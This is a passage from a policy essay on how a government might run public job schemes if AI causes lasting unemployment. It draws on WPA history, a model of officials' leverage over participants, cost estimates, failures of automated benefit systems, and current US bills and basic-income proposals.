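The WPA closed because its workers could find work elsewhere. American unemployment was above 14 per cent in every year from 1931 to 1940, but war orders and the draft had pushed it below 2 per cent by 1943. New Deal officials argued about how long a person should stay on relief, but they never had to plan for millions of people whom private employers would not want again. Displacement by AI could force a government to plan for that.

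### If the jobs do not come back

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the next 30 years but does not estimate how likely they are. In the harshest, productivity grows a percentage point a year faster than the Congressional Budget Office expects, and 6 per cent fewer people have jobs. All the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth. The job losses are much smaller than in the Depression, but they are permanent. Unemployment rises by two percentage points, while the share of adults who are working or looking for work falls by four. Many of the displaced would have stopped looking, so a scheme that allocated places by the unemployment rate would not account for them.

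American figures for late 2026 do not show this happening. Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by a million over the past year. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) attributes the fall to a change in official population estimates, which statisticians do not apply to earlier months. A series that corrects for this shows growth of 337,000. The long-term unemployed made up 28 per cent of the unemployed in November, the highest share since 2021. Berger points out that this is because short-term unemployment has fallen, while long-term unemployment has hardly changed.

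Permanent dependence would increase an official's leverage. The leverage model covered a single demand. Suppose instead that the official repeats the demand every month, and that complying makes the participant worse off by d each time. A participant who refuses loses their place on the scheme with probability p, and is then worse off by L a month. Each month the participant also has probability h of finding an ordinary job as good as the place, which ends the official's leverage.

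Someone who always complies pays d/h on average before finding such a job. Someone who always refuses pays nothing until the official acts, and then loses L a month until a job turns up. That comes to (1 − h)pL / (h × [h + (1 − h)p]) on average. Complying is therefore cheaper as long as

d ≤ L × (1 − h)p / (h + (1 − h)p).

| Average wait for an ordinary job | Most the official can demand, if one refusal in ten costs the place | Most the official can demand, if half of refusals do |
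|---|---|---|
| 4 months (h = 0.25) | 23% of L | 60% of L |
| 20 months (h = 0.05) | 66% of L | 90% of L |
| 100 months (h = 0.01) | 91% of L | 98% of L |

An official who rarely carries out threats has little power when jobs are easy to find, but can demand nearly everything a place on the scheme is worth when a participant expects to wait eight years for a job. The calculation gives a loss in five years the same weight as one next month, so it overstates the effect for people who mainly worry about this month's rent. It may also understate the effect, because it holds L constant and L would probably grow as savings and unemployment insurance ran out.

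If p is zero, the limit is zero, however long the wait. A short-lived scheme can get by with weak protection against dismissal because people soon leave it, but a permanent one needs something closer to the permanent contracts in France. Time limits like the WPA's 18-month rule would not help, since they would send people back to a labour market with no jobs for them. Workers who stay for years do at least have time to learn the rules and organise.

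### The cost of a scheme as large as the WPA

The WPA averaged 2,611,000 cases a month in 1938, according to the series that Wallis and colleagues reprint, and each case is roughly one worker. Dynan and colleagues put the labour force of the 1930s at about 50 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives the size of today's labour force and average private pay of $38 an hour. The wage and overhead below are assumptions.

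| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| WPA cases as a share of the labour force (2.611 million ÷ 50 million) | 5.22% |
| American labour force, October 2026 | 170.683 million |
| Places at the same share | 8.91 million |
| Assumed wage, half the private average | $19 an hour |
| Paid hours in a year (40 × 52) | 2,080 |
| Wages for each place | $39,520 |
| Assumed overhead of 40% for employer contributions, health cover, supervisors and materials | $15,808 |
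| Cost of each place | $55,328 |
| **Cost of the scheme each year** | **$493 billion** |

The cost depends most on the wage. With the same overhead, the scheme would cost $188 billion at the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour and $986 billion at average private pay. The 1930s labour force figure is rounded, and using 55 million instead would reduce the scheme to 8.1 million places and its cost to $448 billion. All these costs are before savings on benefits and extra tax receipts.

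A scheme of 8.9 million places would exceed the number of people unemployed in October, which was 7.1 million. In 1938 about 10 million Americans were unemployed, and the WPA employed roughly a quarter of that number. The same proportion today would be 1.8 million places, costing about $98 billion. In the harshest scenario, 6 per cent of the 163.6 million people now in work, or 9.8 million, would lose their jobs, and places for all of them would cost $543 billion a year. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying everyone a basic income of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

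Dynan and colleagues write that the WPA and the Civilian Conservation Corps each employed about 3 million people. For the Corps, that figure counts everyone who ever served, not its size at any one time, so the New Deal offers no precedent for housing millions of young people in camps at once.

With one supervisor for every 20 people, 8.9 million places would need about 446,000 supervisors, each with some say over other people's livelihoods. Finding and training them would take years. A government might have that long, because job losses in the scenario build up over three decades, whereas Hopkins had only weeks in 1933. But Dynan and colleagues expect gradual losses to create less public pressure for a response, so the government might not use that time.

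### Which work would still be useful

The WPA could build usable roads with unskilled men and shovels. According to Dynan and colleagues, traditional public works would no longer employ large numbers, because construction now relies on skilled workers and machinery. They think public jobs must be easy to create in large numbers with little training or equipment, give people a sense of purpose, and not replace many private jobs producing the same thing.

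AI weakens the case for employing displaced office workers on projects like those of the WPA that wrote state guidebooks and catalogued old public records, because AI models can now draft a guidebook or index scanned documents for very little money. A scheme could still pay people to do the same work by hand, but they would know that a machine could do it, and critics would have good reason to call it make-work. Interviewing elderly residents or checking a catalogue against the original papers would still need people, though far fewer of them.

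Dynan and colleagues suggest caring for children and older people instead. Some kinds of care need few specific skills and little equipment. Many older people will want help they cannot afford, so public carers could add to private care instead of replacing it. Dynan and colleagues expect machines to provide more care over time, but think people will still want human carers, because care is hard to automate fully.

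Care work also has drawbacks that road-building did not. American home care aides typically earned about $17 an hour in 2024, so a scheme paying $19 would draw them away from private agencies unless the agencies raised their pay. Higher pay would help the aides but raise bills for families who pay for care. Some former accountants would make poor or reluctant carers, and a frail person can't easily send one away. The official who assigns carers would also gain power over both the workers who need the wage and the families who need the help. A mayor in a Hungarian village, where public workers already help with social care, could threaten either group.

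Unemployment has not yet fallen mainly on white-collar workers. In October it stood at 2.6 per cent among graduates and 5.8 per cent among people who had not finished high school, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Professional and business services had added 269,000 jobs in a year. A scheme that opened now would mostly attract people with little schooling. If displaced professionals joined later, administrators would have to decide whether to pay them more than others, as the WPA did with skilled workers. Basing pay on previous earnings would mean paying former high earners more than others for the same work.

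Many people want more from a job than income. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans who imagined a future in which robots did almost every job better and more cheaply. Two thirds thought this would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. They also cite an experiment by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues in a refugee camp, where paid work improved wellbeing more than cash alone. Two thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

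These findings support offering jobs as well as cash, but they also imply that officials have more leverage over people who find their work meaningful than over people who merely put up with it. The model subtracts the effort of work from the wage, but for someone who would do the job unpaid, the work itself is a benefit, so losing the job means losing more than the pay.

### Would the state still need its workers?

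*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments respond to citizens partly because citizens vote, but perhaps even more because governments need them to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and a population pushed too far can revolt. If AI systems produced most of the output and did most of the administration and policing, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue but have less influence over what the state did.

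Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. Some writers call the AI version the "intelligence curse". They argue that governments and companies pay for schools, wages and welfare because productive people repay the cost, and that this reason disappears once AI brings a better return. Such a government would have little economic reason to run a good employment scheme, though it might keep a poor one to prevent unrest.

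A state that needs people's labour does not necessarily treat them well. Southern planters, the Nazi government and Bulgaria's rulers all wanted workers, and all used state power to get them cheaply. A government that needs workers may bargain with them or coerce them, depending on whether they can vote, organise and leave. A state that did not need its people's labour would have less reason to conscript them, so they would face neglect more than forced work.

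AI profits also differ from oil as a source of revenue. Many oil states own the oil, but the United States would have to tax companies and shareholders, and it currently taxes capital lightly. In their harshest scenario, Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of 15 per cent on the new capital income, compared with 25.9 per cent on the income of the richest fifth overall. Federal debt after 30 years is therefore only 49 per cent of GDP lower, the same improvement as in a scenario with half the extra growth. If the gains went to both capital and labour within the richest fifth, debt would be lower by 94 per cent of GDP. So a government could need its workers less and still be short of money for a scheme, while depending heavily on a few large firms. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and argues for passing it before governments lose the incentive to look after citizens.

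Elections give governments a reason to listen to people whose labour they do not need. American pensioners pay little tax on wages, yet Social Security and Medicare are among the best-protected programmes in the budget. The New Deal suggests that votes matter separately from work, since senators from states where many poor people could not vote gave weak support to relief pay. However, Dynan and colleagues attribute the pensioners' protection largely to a belief that they earned their benefits by working. People whom AI shut out of work at 25 could not make that claim. They would also build up smaller pensions unless Congress changed the formula.

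Oil states vary widely in how well they provide for their people. *Position* is wrong that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea, with similar resource income per head, reduced them only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, argue that oil-rich rulers pay for generous welfare when subversive movements threaten them. If so, a government may support people it doesn't need because it fears them. That protection lasts only while people can revolt, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to make revolt much harder.

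Norway managed its oil more safely by putting the revenue into a public fund, and it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it struck oil in 1969. Researchers disagree about whether oil weakens democracy at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no robust link in 2011. Existing institutions seem to matter a good deal, which is encouraging for established democracies but less so for places where a dominant party already controls the jobs.

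The argument also depends on AI replacing nearly everyone. Even in Dynan and colleagues' harshest scenario, 94 per cent of workers keep their jobs, and the government still needs them. The political danger would then be that the working majority loses interest in the jobless minority. Economists disagree about how much income could shift from workers to owners. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones have shown that owners' share might settle well below 100 per cent even with nearly full automation, while Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect it to come close to 100.

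*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that states may lose interest in most citizens but doubts that everyone would lose power. It expects power to concentrate among capital owners, executives and senior officials, unless AI systems escape control. It also argues that governments could tax AI income heavily, and that slow changes leave time to respond. But this would be little comfort to someone on an employment scheme, since those few powerful people would control the scheme. Governments would also have to pass the taxes before the people who would pay them became too powerful to tax.

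### Automated decisions about benefits

A government running a job scheme with millions of participants and too few supervisors would be tempted to use software to manage it. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems can apply policy more consistently than human officials, and that they do not take bribes or build up a following of their own. In a Hungarian village, software that filled places strictly by time out of work would stop the mayor from handing them out as favours.

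Togo provides some evidence that software can find people whom local officials might miss. During the pandemic in 2020, it paid emergency cash by mobile phone and used machine learning on phone records to estimate who was poor. Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues found that this method left out 4 to 21 per cent fewer of the people it should have reached than the area-based methods the government considered. It would have left out 9 to 35 per cent more than selection from a full register of households, which Togo did not have.

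Automated systems that took money away have a much worse record. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran on a large scale from 2016 to 2019, checked for welfare overpayments by averaging a person's yearly income over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job and then correctly reported no earnings while on benefit, the program counted A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those on benefit, and the person had to prove otherwise. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Tribunal members ruled against the method in individual cases from 2017, but the department did not appeal, so no higher court tested it until 2019. A royal commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

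From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used software called MiDAS to accuse unemployment claimants of fraud, often with no human check. The state fined people up to four times the disputed sum and took money from their wages and tax refunds. When it reviewed 22,427 cases decided by the software alone, it found no fraud in 93 per cent.

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. Staff examined the high-scoring applications but could not see what had caused the score. In a wider crackdown, the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded full repayment over small mistakes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

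None of these systems used a modern language model, which might have spotted that yearly income is a poor guide to what someone earned in a particular fortnight. But better software would not have fixed Australia's rule that claimants must disprove the debt, or the Dutch rule requiring full repayment. Consistency also made the damage worse, because Robodebt applied the same mistake across the whole country, while a prejudiced clerk harms only the people he or she deals with.

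Software also makes it cheaper to monitor participants. India already checks attendance with photographs, and *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* cites a 2019 index that found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. In the model, monitoring raises p for anything it can detect, such as missing a rally or posting a complaint online. According to the table above, this matters most where other jobs are easy to find, because participants who can't find other work already give in to weak threats.

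Sorting workers by their politics also takes much less work now. In 1938 someone had to look up the party registration of each WPA worker in two Kentucky counties. Many American states now keep party registration in electronic voter files, which a computer could match against a payroll of 8.9 million people in minutes. Venezuela's government sorted people by their politics without AI in 2004, when it circulated a list of several million people who had signed a petition to remove President Hugo Chávez. Chang-Tai Hsieh, Edward Miguel and colleagues matched the list to household surveys. After the list came out, the signers' earnings fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

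The Kentucky investigation relied on affidavits from people who had seen or felt the pressure. If software moved opponents down a waiting list, applicants would see only a longer wait, and there would be no foreman's order to report. Investigators could learn what had happened from the software's records, but only if the government kept them and let an outside body inspect them.

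## Current proposals checked against the record

Several bills in Congress would pay for public jobs if AI caused mass job loss, but none has come to a vote. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them after 3 January 2027. President Trump could veto anything the new Democratic Congress passed, so the sponsors have time to improve the drafts.

### Casar's AI tax and a second WPA

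Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 6 August. It would tax large AI companies to fund a Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) presents the original WPA as proof that a government can create jobs quickly on a large scale. He concedes that it had flaws to learn from but does not name them.

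According to PRIA's summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company would owe either 2 per cent of the market value of the tokens (small units of text) that its models process or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services and some deals with related firms, whichever is larger. Both rates rise when unemployment goes above 5 per cent, on a measure that includes people who have stopped looking because they think there are no jobs. The Labor Department would award the money in competitive grants for work in 17 fields, from child care to local news, and up to a fifth could go to training. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) lists states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions among the eligible recipients.

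The starting rates would pay for only a small programme. At 3 per cent, every $100 billion of taxable sales would raise $3 billion, enough for about 54,000 places at the $55,328 a place estimated earlier. Employing the same proportion of the unemployed as the WPA did would cost $98 billion a year, which would require $3.3 trillion of taxable sales at 3 per cent, or a rate of about 20 per cent on $500 billion of sales. Casar proposes adjusting the rate as often as necessary to stop AI from raising unemployment, and cites a fee on telephone companies that officials reset every quarter.

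Linking the tax to unemployment creates a problem, because official statistics count people in paid public jobs as employed. If the programme hired 1.8 million unemployed people, the unemployment rate would fall by about one percentage point. The tax rate could then fall too, even though the 1.8 million would still need to be paid. Congress could avoid this by counting participants as unemployed when setting the tax rate. It would also have to protect the statisticians from political pressure. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a weak jobs report, and a tax that depended on the bureau's figures would give a president another reason to interfere.

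Under competitive grants, the Labor Department picks the grantees and the grantees pick the workers, so two sets of officials have discretion. In the 1970s, the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act gave local governments federal money that, at its peak, employed more than 700,000 people. Some governments used the money to pay staff they would have hired anyway or to reward political friends, and Congress ended the jobs in 1981.

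### A legal right to a job

Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants everyone to have an enforceable right to a job. Her office's announcement, *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026), describes a permanent, federally funded, locally managed programme with health cover and union rights. The proposal is a resolution, so it would create no jobs even if the House adopted it. The announcement also refers to "surging" unemployment, which is hard to reconcile with a national rate of about 4 per cent, although Black unemployment is higher.

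Bonnie Watson Coleman, a New Jersey Democrat, has drafted a bill to test a job guarantee. The *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would fund trials in up to 15 areas where unemployment is at least one and a half times the national rate, a threshold of about 6 per cent at present. Each area would have to employ every adult resident who applied. Workers would receive the highest of the legal minimum wage, the prevailing wage for similar work and any union rate, along with health cover comparable to that of federal employees. The bill bans using them to replace existing staff.

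Only people who lived in the area when it became eligible would qualify. That stops newcomers from overwhelming a small trial, but a participant who moved away to escape a bad supervisor would lose access to a job.

In *The Case for a Job Guarantee* (2020), Pavlina Tcherneva argues for a guarantee mainly as a labour standard. She notes that a legal minimum wage does nothing for someone nobody will hire, so the real minimum is zero. A public job open to everyone at $15 an hour, with health cover and paid leave, would set the floor instead. Private wages rose in Andhra Pradesh after the state improved its payments, which supports her argument. The same effect on wages also explains why employers like the southern planters would resist a guarantee more strongly than a small relief programme.

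### Kelly's national service jobs and Sperling's case for full employment

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in the Senate in September. Taxes on technology companies would finance its AI Horizon Fund (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026), which Kelly's office describes as a trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Supporters quoted by his office praise the bill's training, higher unemployment benefits and large expansion of national service jobs for young people whom AI has kept out of entry-level work (*Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026).

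If the new jobs follow the model of AmeriCorps, the existing federal service programme, they will give young people valuable experience but weak protection. AmeriCorps members receive a living allowance instead of a wage, and the law generally does not treat them as employees. They may not campaign, strike or organise a union while on duty. In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled nearly $400 million of AmeriCorps grants, ending thousands of members' service early. A court restored the grants in June, but only in the states that had sued.

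Gene Sperling, who joined Casar's launch and praised Kelly's bill, argues more broadly that the goal should be full employment, not equal payments to everyone. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) objects that basic income and AI dividends undervalue the purpose and social contact that work gives people, ignore how full employment raises wages and workers' power, use up money that could create jobs, and miss the chance to fill shortages in care and education. Sperling calls the jobs that would fill those shortages "double dignity" jobs because they would help both the workers and the people they serve.

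Sperling's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* compares Andrew Yang's proposed basic income, which would cost more than $3 trillion a year, with 20 million jobs at $75,000 each, which would cost $1.5 trillion. But 20 million is almost three times the number of Americans unemployed in October, and the comparison is between the gross cost of a basic income and the cost of jobs for only a small part of the population. Sperling also cites higher lifetime earnings among Civilian Conservation Corps members, but that research did not measure the effect of joining.

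Sperling condemns work requirements that punish people with paperwork. However, supporters of those requirements use the argument that the public will support help only for people who contribute. A government that justified its job scheme this way would find it harder to defend a decent income for people who turned the job down.

### What the drafts promise workers

The entries for Watson Coleman's pilot come from the bill itself. The other columns come from sponsors' announcements and published summaries, which may omit clauses, so a proposal marked "not mentioned" there may still have a rule on that point.

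| | Casar's bill | Watson Coleman's pilot | Pressley's resolution | Kelly's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse | Not mentioned | Only applicants get jobs; no clause on whether refusing affects other benefits | Jobs for adults "seeking employment"; penalties not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Fallback income | Not mentioned | No clause | Not mentioned | Higher unemployment benefits |
| Who selects | Labor Department picks grantees, which hire workers | Labor Department picks areas; every eligible applicant gets a job | Every adult has a right to a job | Not mentioned |
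| Pay | At least the applicable minimum, with health cover and 12 weeks' paid leave | Highest of legal minimum, prevailing wage and union rate, with health cover | "Dignified wages"; no figure | Not mentioned |
| Dismissal and appeal | Not mentioned | For negligence or disruption, with a review | "Full worker rights and union protections" | Not mentioned |
| Political activity | Not mentioned | No clause | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
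| Audit | Yearly report by the programme's director | Yearly audit by the Labor Department's inspector general | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| End date | None mentioned; priority for permanent jobs | Three years after the grant | None; permanent | Not mentioned |

The right to refuse a guaranteed job needs the most attention. State unemployment offices can stop benefits for claimants who turn down "suitable work", and a public job at the prevailing wage would probably count. A state could also require claimants to apply for one. The pilot would then work much like workfare, even if nobody intended that. The bill could prevent this with one sentence stating that refusing or leaving a guaranteed job does not affect any other benefit.

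Existing law partly makes up for the lack of rules on politics. Provisions derived from the Hatch Act still make it a federal crime to ask people on work relief for political contributions, to use relief money to coerce their votes, or to give a party lists of their names for political purposes. But a worker pressured in these ways depends on federal prosecutors, who answer to the president. The ban on giving names to parties also would not clearly stop a government from sorting its own payroll by party registration.

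The pilot's right of review is better than the WPA's informal appeals, but the bill leaves the procedure to the labour secretary and does not require pay to continue during the review. Its inspector general's independence depends on the president. Trump dismissed the Labor Department's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others, and a judge later held the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

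Researchers would evaluate the pilot's effects on employment, poverty, health, imprisonment and air quality, among other things, but not on complaints or political pressure. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), by two economists at Google DeepMind, shows that assessing political effects is practical. It rates 11 policies on criteria that include "agency and democratic empowerment".

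### Proposals that pay people instead of employing them

In June, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework with three levels of response. At about 5 per cent unemployment, it recommends investment accounts for all Americans, insurance for people who take lower-paid jobs, and training. At about 10 per cent, it adds longer unemployment insurance and monthly payments for people whose insurance has run out and for new entrants who cannot find work. Those who chose jobs in fields with shortages, such as care and teaching, would receive more. If unemployment rose beyond historical peaks, it recommends broader income support and substantially more public investment in face-to-face work. It includes basic income only as one candidate to study.

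Anthropic develops AI, so it would pay some of the taxes under discussion. Its framework includes levies on AI use only at the highest level, and only as possible measures, while Casar's tax would start at today's unemployment rate. The company writes that it is willing to pay its fair share but doesn't name a rate. It supports regulating the pace of job losses at 10 per cent unemployment if the rules apply to all firms, although this would reduce its sales. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also commits $200 million to research on such policies, so some of the evidence that lawmakers use will come from studies the company paid for.

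The monthly payments would leave people freer than an assigned job would, because participants choose whether to take the shortage roles. But new entrants would have to document their search for work, and in Nebraska most people who lost Medicaid at renewal had failed to supply information. The framework also warns that if work became permanently scarce, some measures could do harm by strengthening the link between income and employment. This is a serious objection to any job guarantee, since a government that had built its safety net around jobs might find it hard to support people without them.

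Senator Ron Wyden's bill would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Litan proposes a separate insurance for displaced workers in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) argues that ordinary welfare programmes can handle any amount of AI unemployment, because most Americans already have no job at any given time and richer countries can more easily afford to support people without jobs. The argument is persuasive about funding but less so about politics, since voters are more willing to support children and pensioners than adults of working age.

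The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez has argued for running more benefits through unions. In Denmark, Sweden and Finland, funds with close ties to unions pay most earnings-related unemployment insurance. This gives workers a reason to join a union and an organisation that can oppose the government. Unions could misuse this role. In Argentina, prosecutors accused some *piquetero* leaders of misusing work schemes. The law should therefore let people join the fund without joining the union, as it does in the Nordic countries.

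Other members of Congress want the public to own part of the industry. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. A dividend from a fund holding these shares would reach people without officials choosing who gets it, but its size would depend on share prices, which fell sharply this autumn.

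Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas, and Mike Solon, a former Senate aide, oppose any new programmes. The strongest evidence for their view is that earlier technologies destroyed many occupations without causing permanent mass unemployment, and that unemployment is low now. Programmes also outlast the emergencies that justify them, as Bulgaria's labour service did. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not excuse failing to help workers today. Congress could partly satisfy both sides by passing the rules now and releasing money only if job losses reached a set level, although Gramm and Solon would have reason to doubt that the level would stay fixed.

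### Rules that the evidence supports

These rules bear on participants' autonomy and on political control, not on whether a scheme is good value.

- Let people refuse or leave without losing other benefits. Hungarian jobseekers could not, and many had no other source of work than the mayor.
- Give a place to everyone who qualifies. If places run short, fill them by date of application or by lottery. Argentina's 2002 programme lost much of its protection against brokers when it closed to new applicants.
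- Record applications automatically. Indian officials avoided paying the unemployment allowance by not issuing dated receipts.
- Make it cheaper for the government responsible to provide work than to turn people away, as India's 2005 act tried to do and its 2025 act does not.
- Keep paying dismissed workers until someone outside the agency has decided their appeal. WPA workers who won an appeal could still wait months for it.
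- Divide the power to choose projects, hire workers and supervise them, as the Civilian Conservation Corps did.
- Fund the scheme for several years and ban tests of belief. Congress ended the Federal Theatre through a one-year spending bill and used the same bills to exclude Communists.
- Count participants separately in employment statistics, so that ministers can't present them as proof of an ordinary recovery.

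The evidence for these rules varies in quality. The cost of turning people away follows from arithmetic, and India's experience with unrecorded applications is well documented. The evidence for dividing powers comes mostly from one American agency, and no experiment has tested how independent appeals affect political pressure. All the rules also depend on courts and elections that can make a government obey them.

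### Where the rules conflict

Local officials know which roads flood and which residents need care, but they also know which residents support them politically. A scheme can use their knowledge of local needs by letting them propose projects while a separate office fills the jobs from an open queue. The WPA tried a version of this, and it failed where local relief offices controlled the referrals. Casar's bill could adopt this separation by requiring grantees to hire from a public list. Nonprofits would object, rightly for some jobs, that a person hired this way may be a poor carer. Grantees could reject unsuitable applicants for stated reasons, and those applicants would keep their place in the queue.

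A careful scheme also takes time to set up. French towns usually spent three or four years preparing, whereas the Civil Works Administration employed millions within two months, with plenty of graft. A government can avoid much of this trade-off by writing the rules, forms and computer systems before it needs them. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, quoted by Rep. Greg Casar's office, recommends designing and testing a modern WPA now. Watson Coleman's 15 areas would be one way to do this. If mass job loss came before the rules were ready, the safest quick response would be to pay cash through existing systems, because a bad job scheme is harder to correct once people's wages depend on it.

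The records that auditors need also let officials watch participants. India's attendance app tracked workers without stopping supervisors from cheating, while the reform in Bihar, which checked officials instead, saved money without reducing the number of people who got work. Audits should concentrate on people who handle money and assign places. Workers should be able to see their own records, but the public needs only totals for each project. Publishing only totals would make it harder for neighbours to spot invented workers, as villagers in Andhra Pradesh did, so independent auditors would have to interview a random sample of participants.

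Better pay and benefits give a scheme's managers more to threaten workers with, and health cover is the largest such benefit in the American bills. Family cover through an employer cost an average of about $27,000 in 2025, or $2,250 a month, so a parent dismissed from one of Casar's jobs could lose the wage plus cover worth more than half that wage. The parent might then struggle to get Medicaid without 80 hours a month of other qualifying activity. Lower pay would reduce this dependence only by making participants poorer and leaving private employers freer to set their own terms. Congress could instead keep dismissed workers insured for a fixed period, whatever the reason for dismissal.

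### Would a basic income beside the job protect people better?

Supporters of basic income argue that people are free to refuse a job only if they can live without it. A payment that no official can stop would let participants leave a bad foreman, and would also support those who can't work or who care for relatives. Officials wouldn't have to ask why someone is out of work, as every benefit office must.

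The leverage model complicates this argument. A basic income goes to people whether or not they work, so it doesn't change how much a participant loses by being dismissed. An unemployment benefit reduces that loss because it starts when the wage stops. Suppose a place is worth 800 a month after allowing for the effort, and an official carries out half of all threats. The first column of figures uses the original model. The second assumes that wellbeing rises as the square root of income, so an extra sum matters less to people the more they already have.

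| Income besides the job | Most the official can demand, original model | Most the official can demand, if losses hurt poorer people more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 600 |
| 500 a month for everyone, in work or not | 400 | 447 |
| 500 a month only for those out of work, with no sanctions | 150 | 159 |
| The same benefit, if a dismissed worker can't claim it | 400 | 600 |

In the more realistic version of the model, the basic income reduces the official's leverage by about a quarter, while a secure unemployment benefit of the same size reduces it by nearly three quarters. American unemployment insurance usually excludes people who quit without good cause or are dismissed for misconduct. If a supervisor's word were enough to establish misconduct, the benefit would protect no one from that supervisor. The best protection in the model is therefore a benefit paid whatever the reason for leaving.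 A basic income is the better choice where nobody trusts the benefit office to follow that rule.

A benefit paid only to the unemployed would cost far less than a basic income. Paying $15,000 a year to the 7.1 million people unemployed in October would cost about $107 billion, while paying it to everyone would cost more than $5 trillion. Supporters of basic income rightly object that the second figure overstates the cost, since most taxpayers would get back in cash much of what they paid in extra tax. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who favours the policy, calculated in 2017 that a basic income of $12,000 for adults and $6,000 for children would cost $539 billion after allowing for this, about a sixth of the gross cost. That would still require much higher tax rates.

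Critics also expect people to stop working. In an American trial partly funded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group, according to Eva Vivalt and colleagues. A permanent national payment might have a different effect. Working less is a loss if society needs the work, but a benefit if AI has made that work unnecessary.

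Public opinion is probably the larger obstacle. In a 2020 Pew survey, 54 per cent of Americans opposed a basic income of $1,000 a month and 45 per cent favoured it. In a 2018 Civis Analytics poll, 52 per cent supported a job guarantee and 29 per cent opposed it when the question mentioned funding it with a tax on high earners. The questions differed and both polls predate the current alarm about AI, so they are weak evidence of what voters would support now, but they fit Sperling's view that Americans prefer jobs to cash.

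Politicians can exploit cash payments too. Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito found that households just poor enough to receive a new cash benefit in Uruguay were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the government than households just above the limit. In Alaska, which pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half in 2016, and candidates have competed over its size ever since. Epoch AI notes that rich countries have long kept up large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, but that these depend on taxpayers continuing to enforce them on one another. An Alaskan governor can cut the dividend only for everyone, which angers every voter at once, while a mayor who controls jobs can punish one critic without giving the rest of the village a reason to complain.
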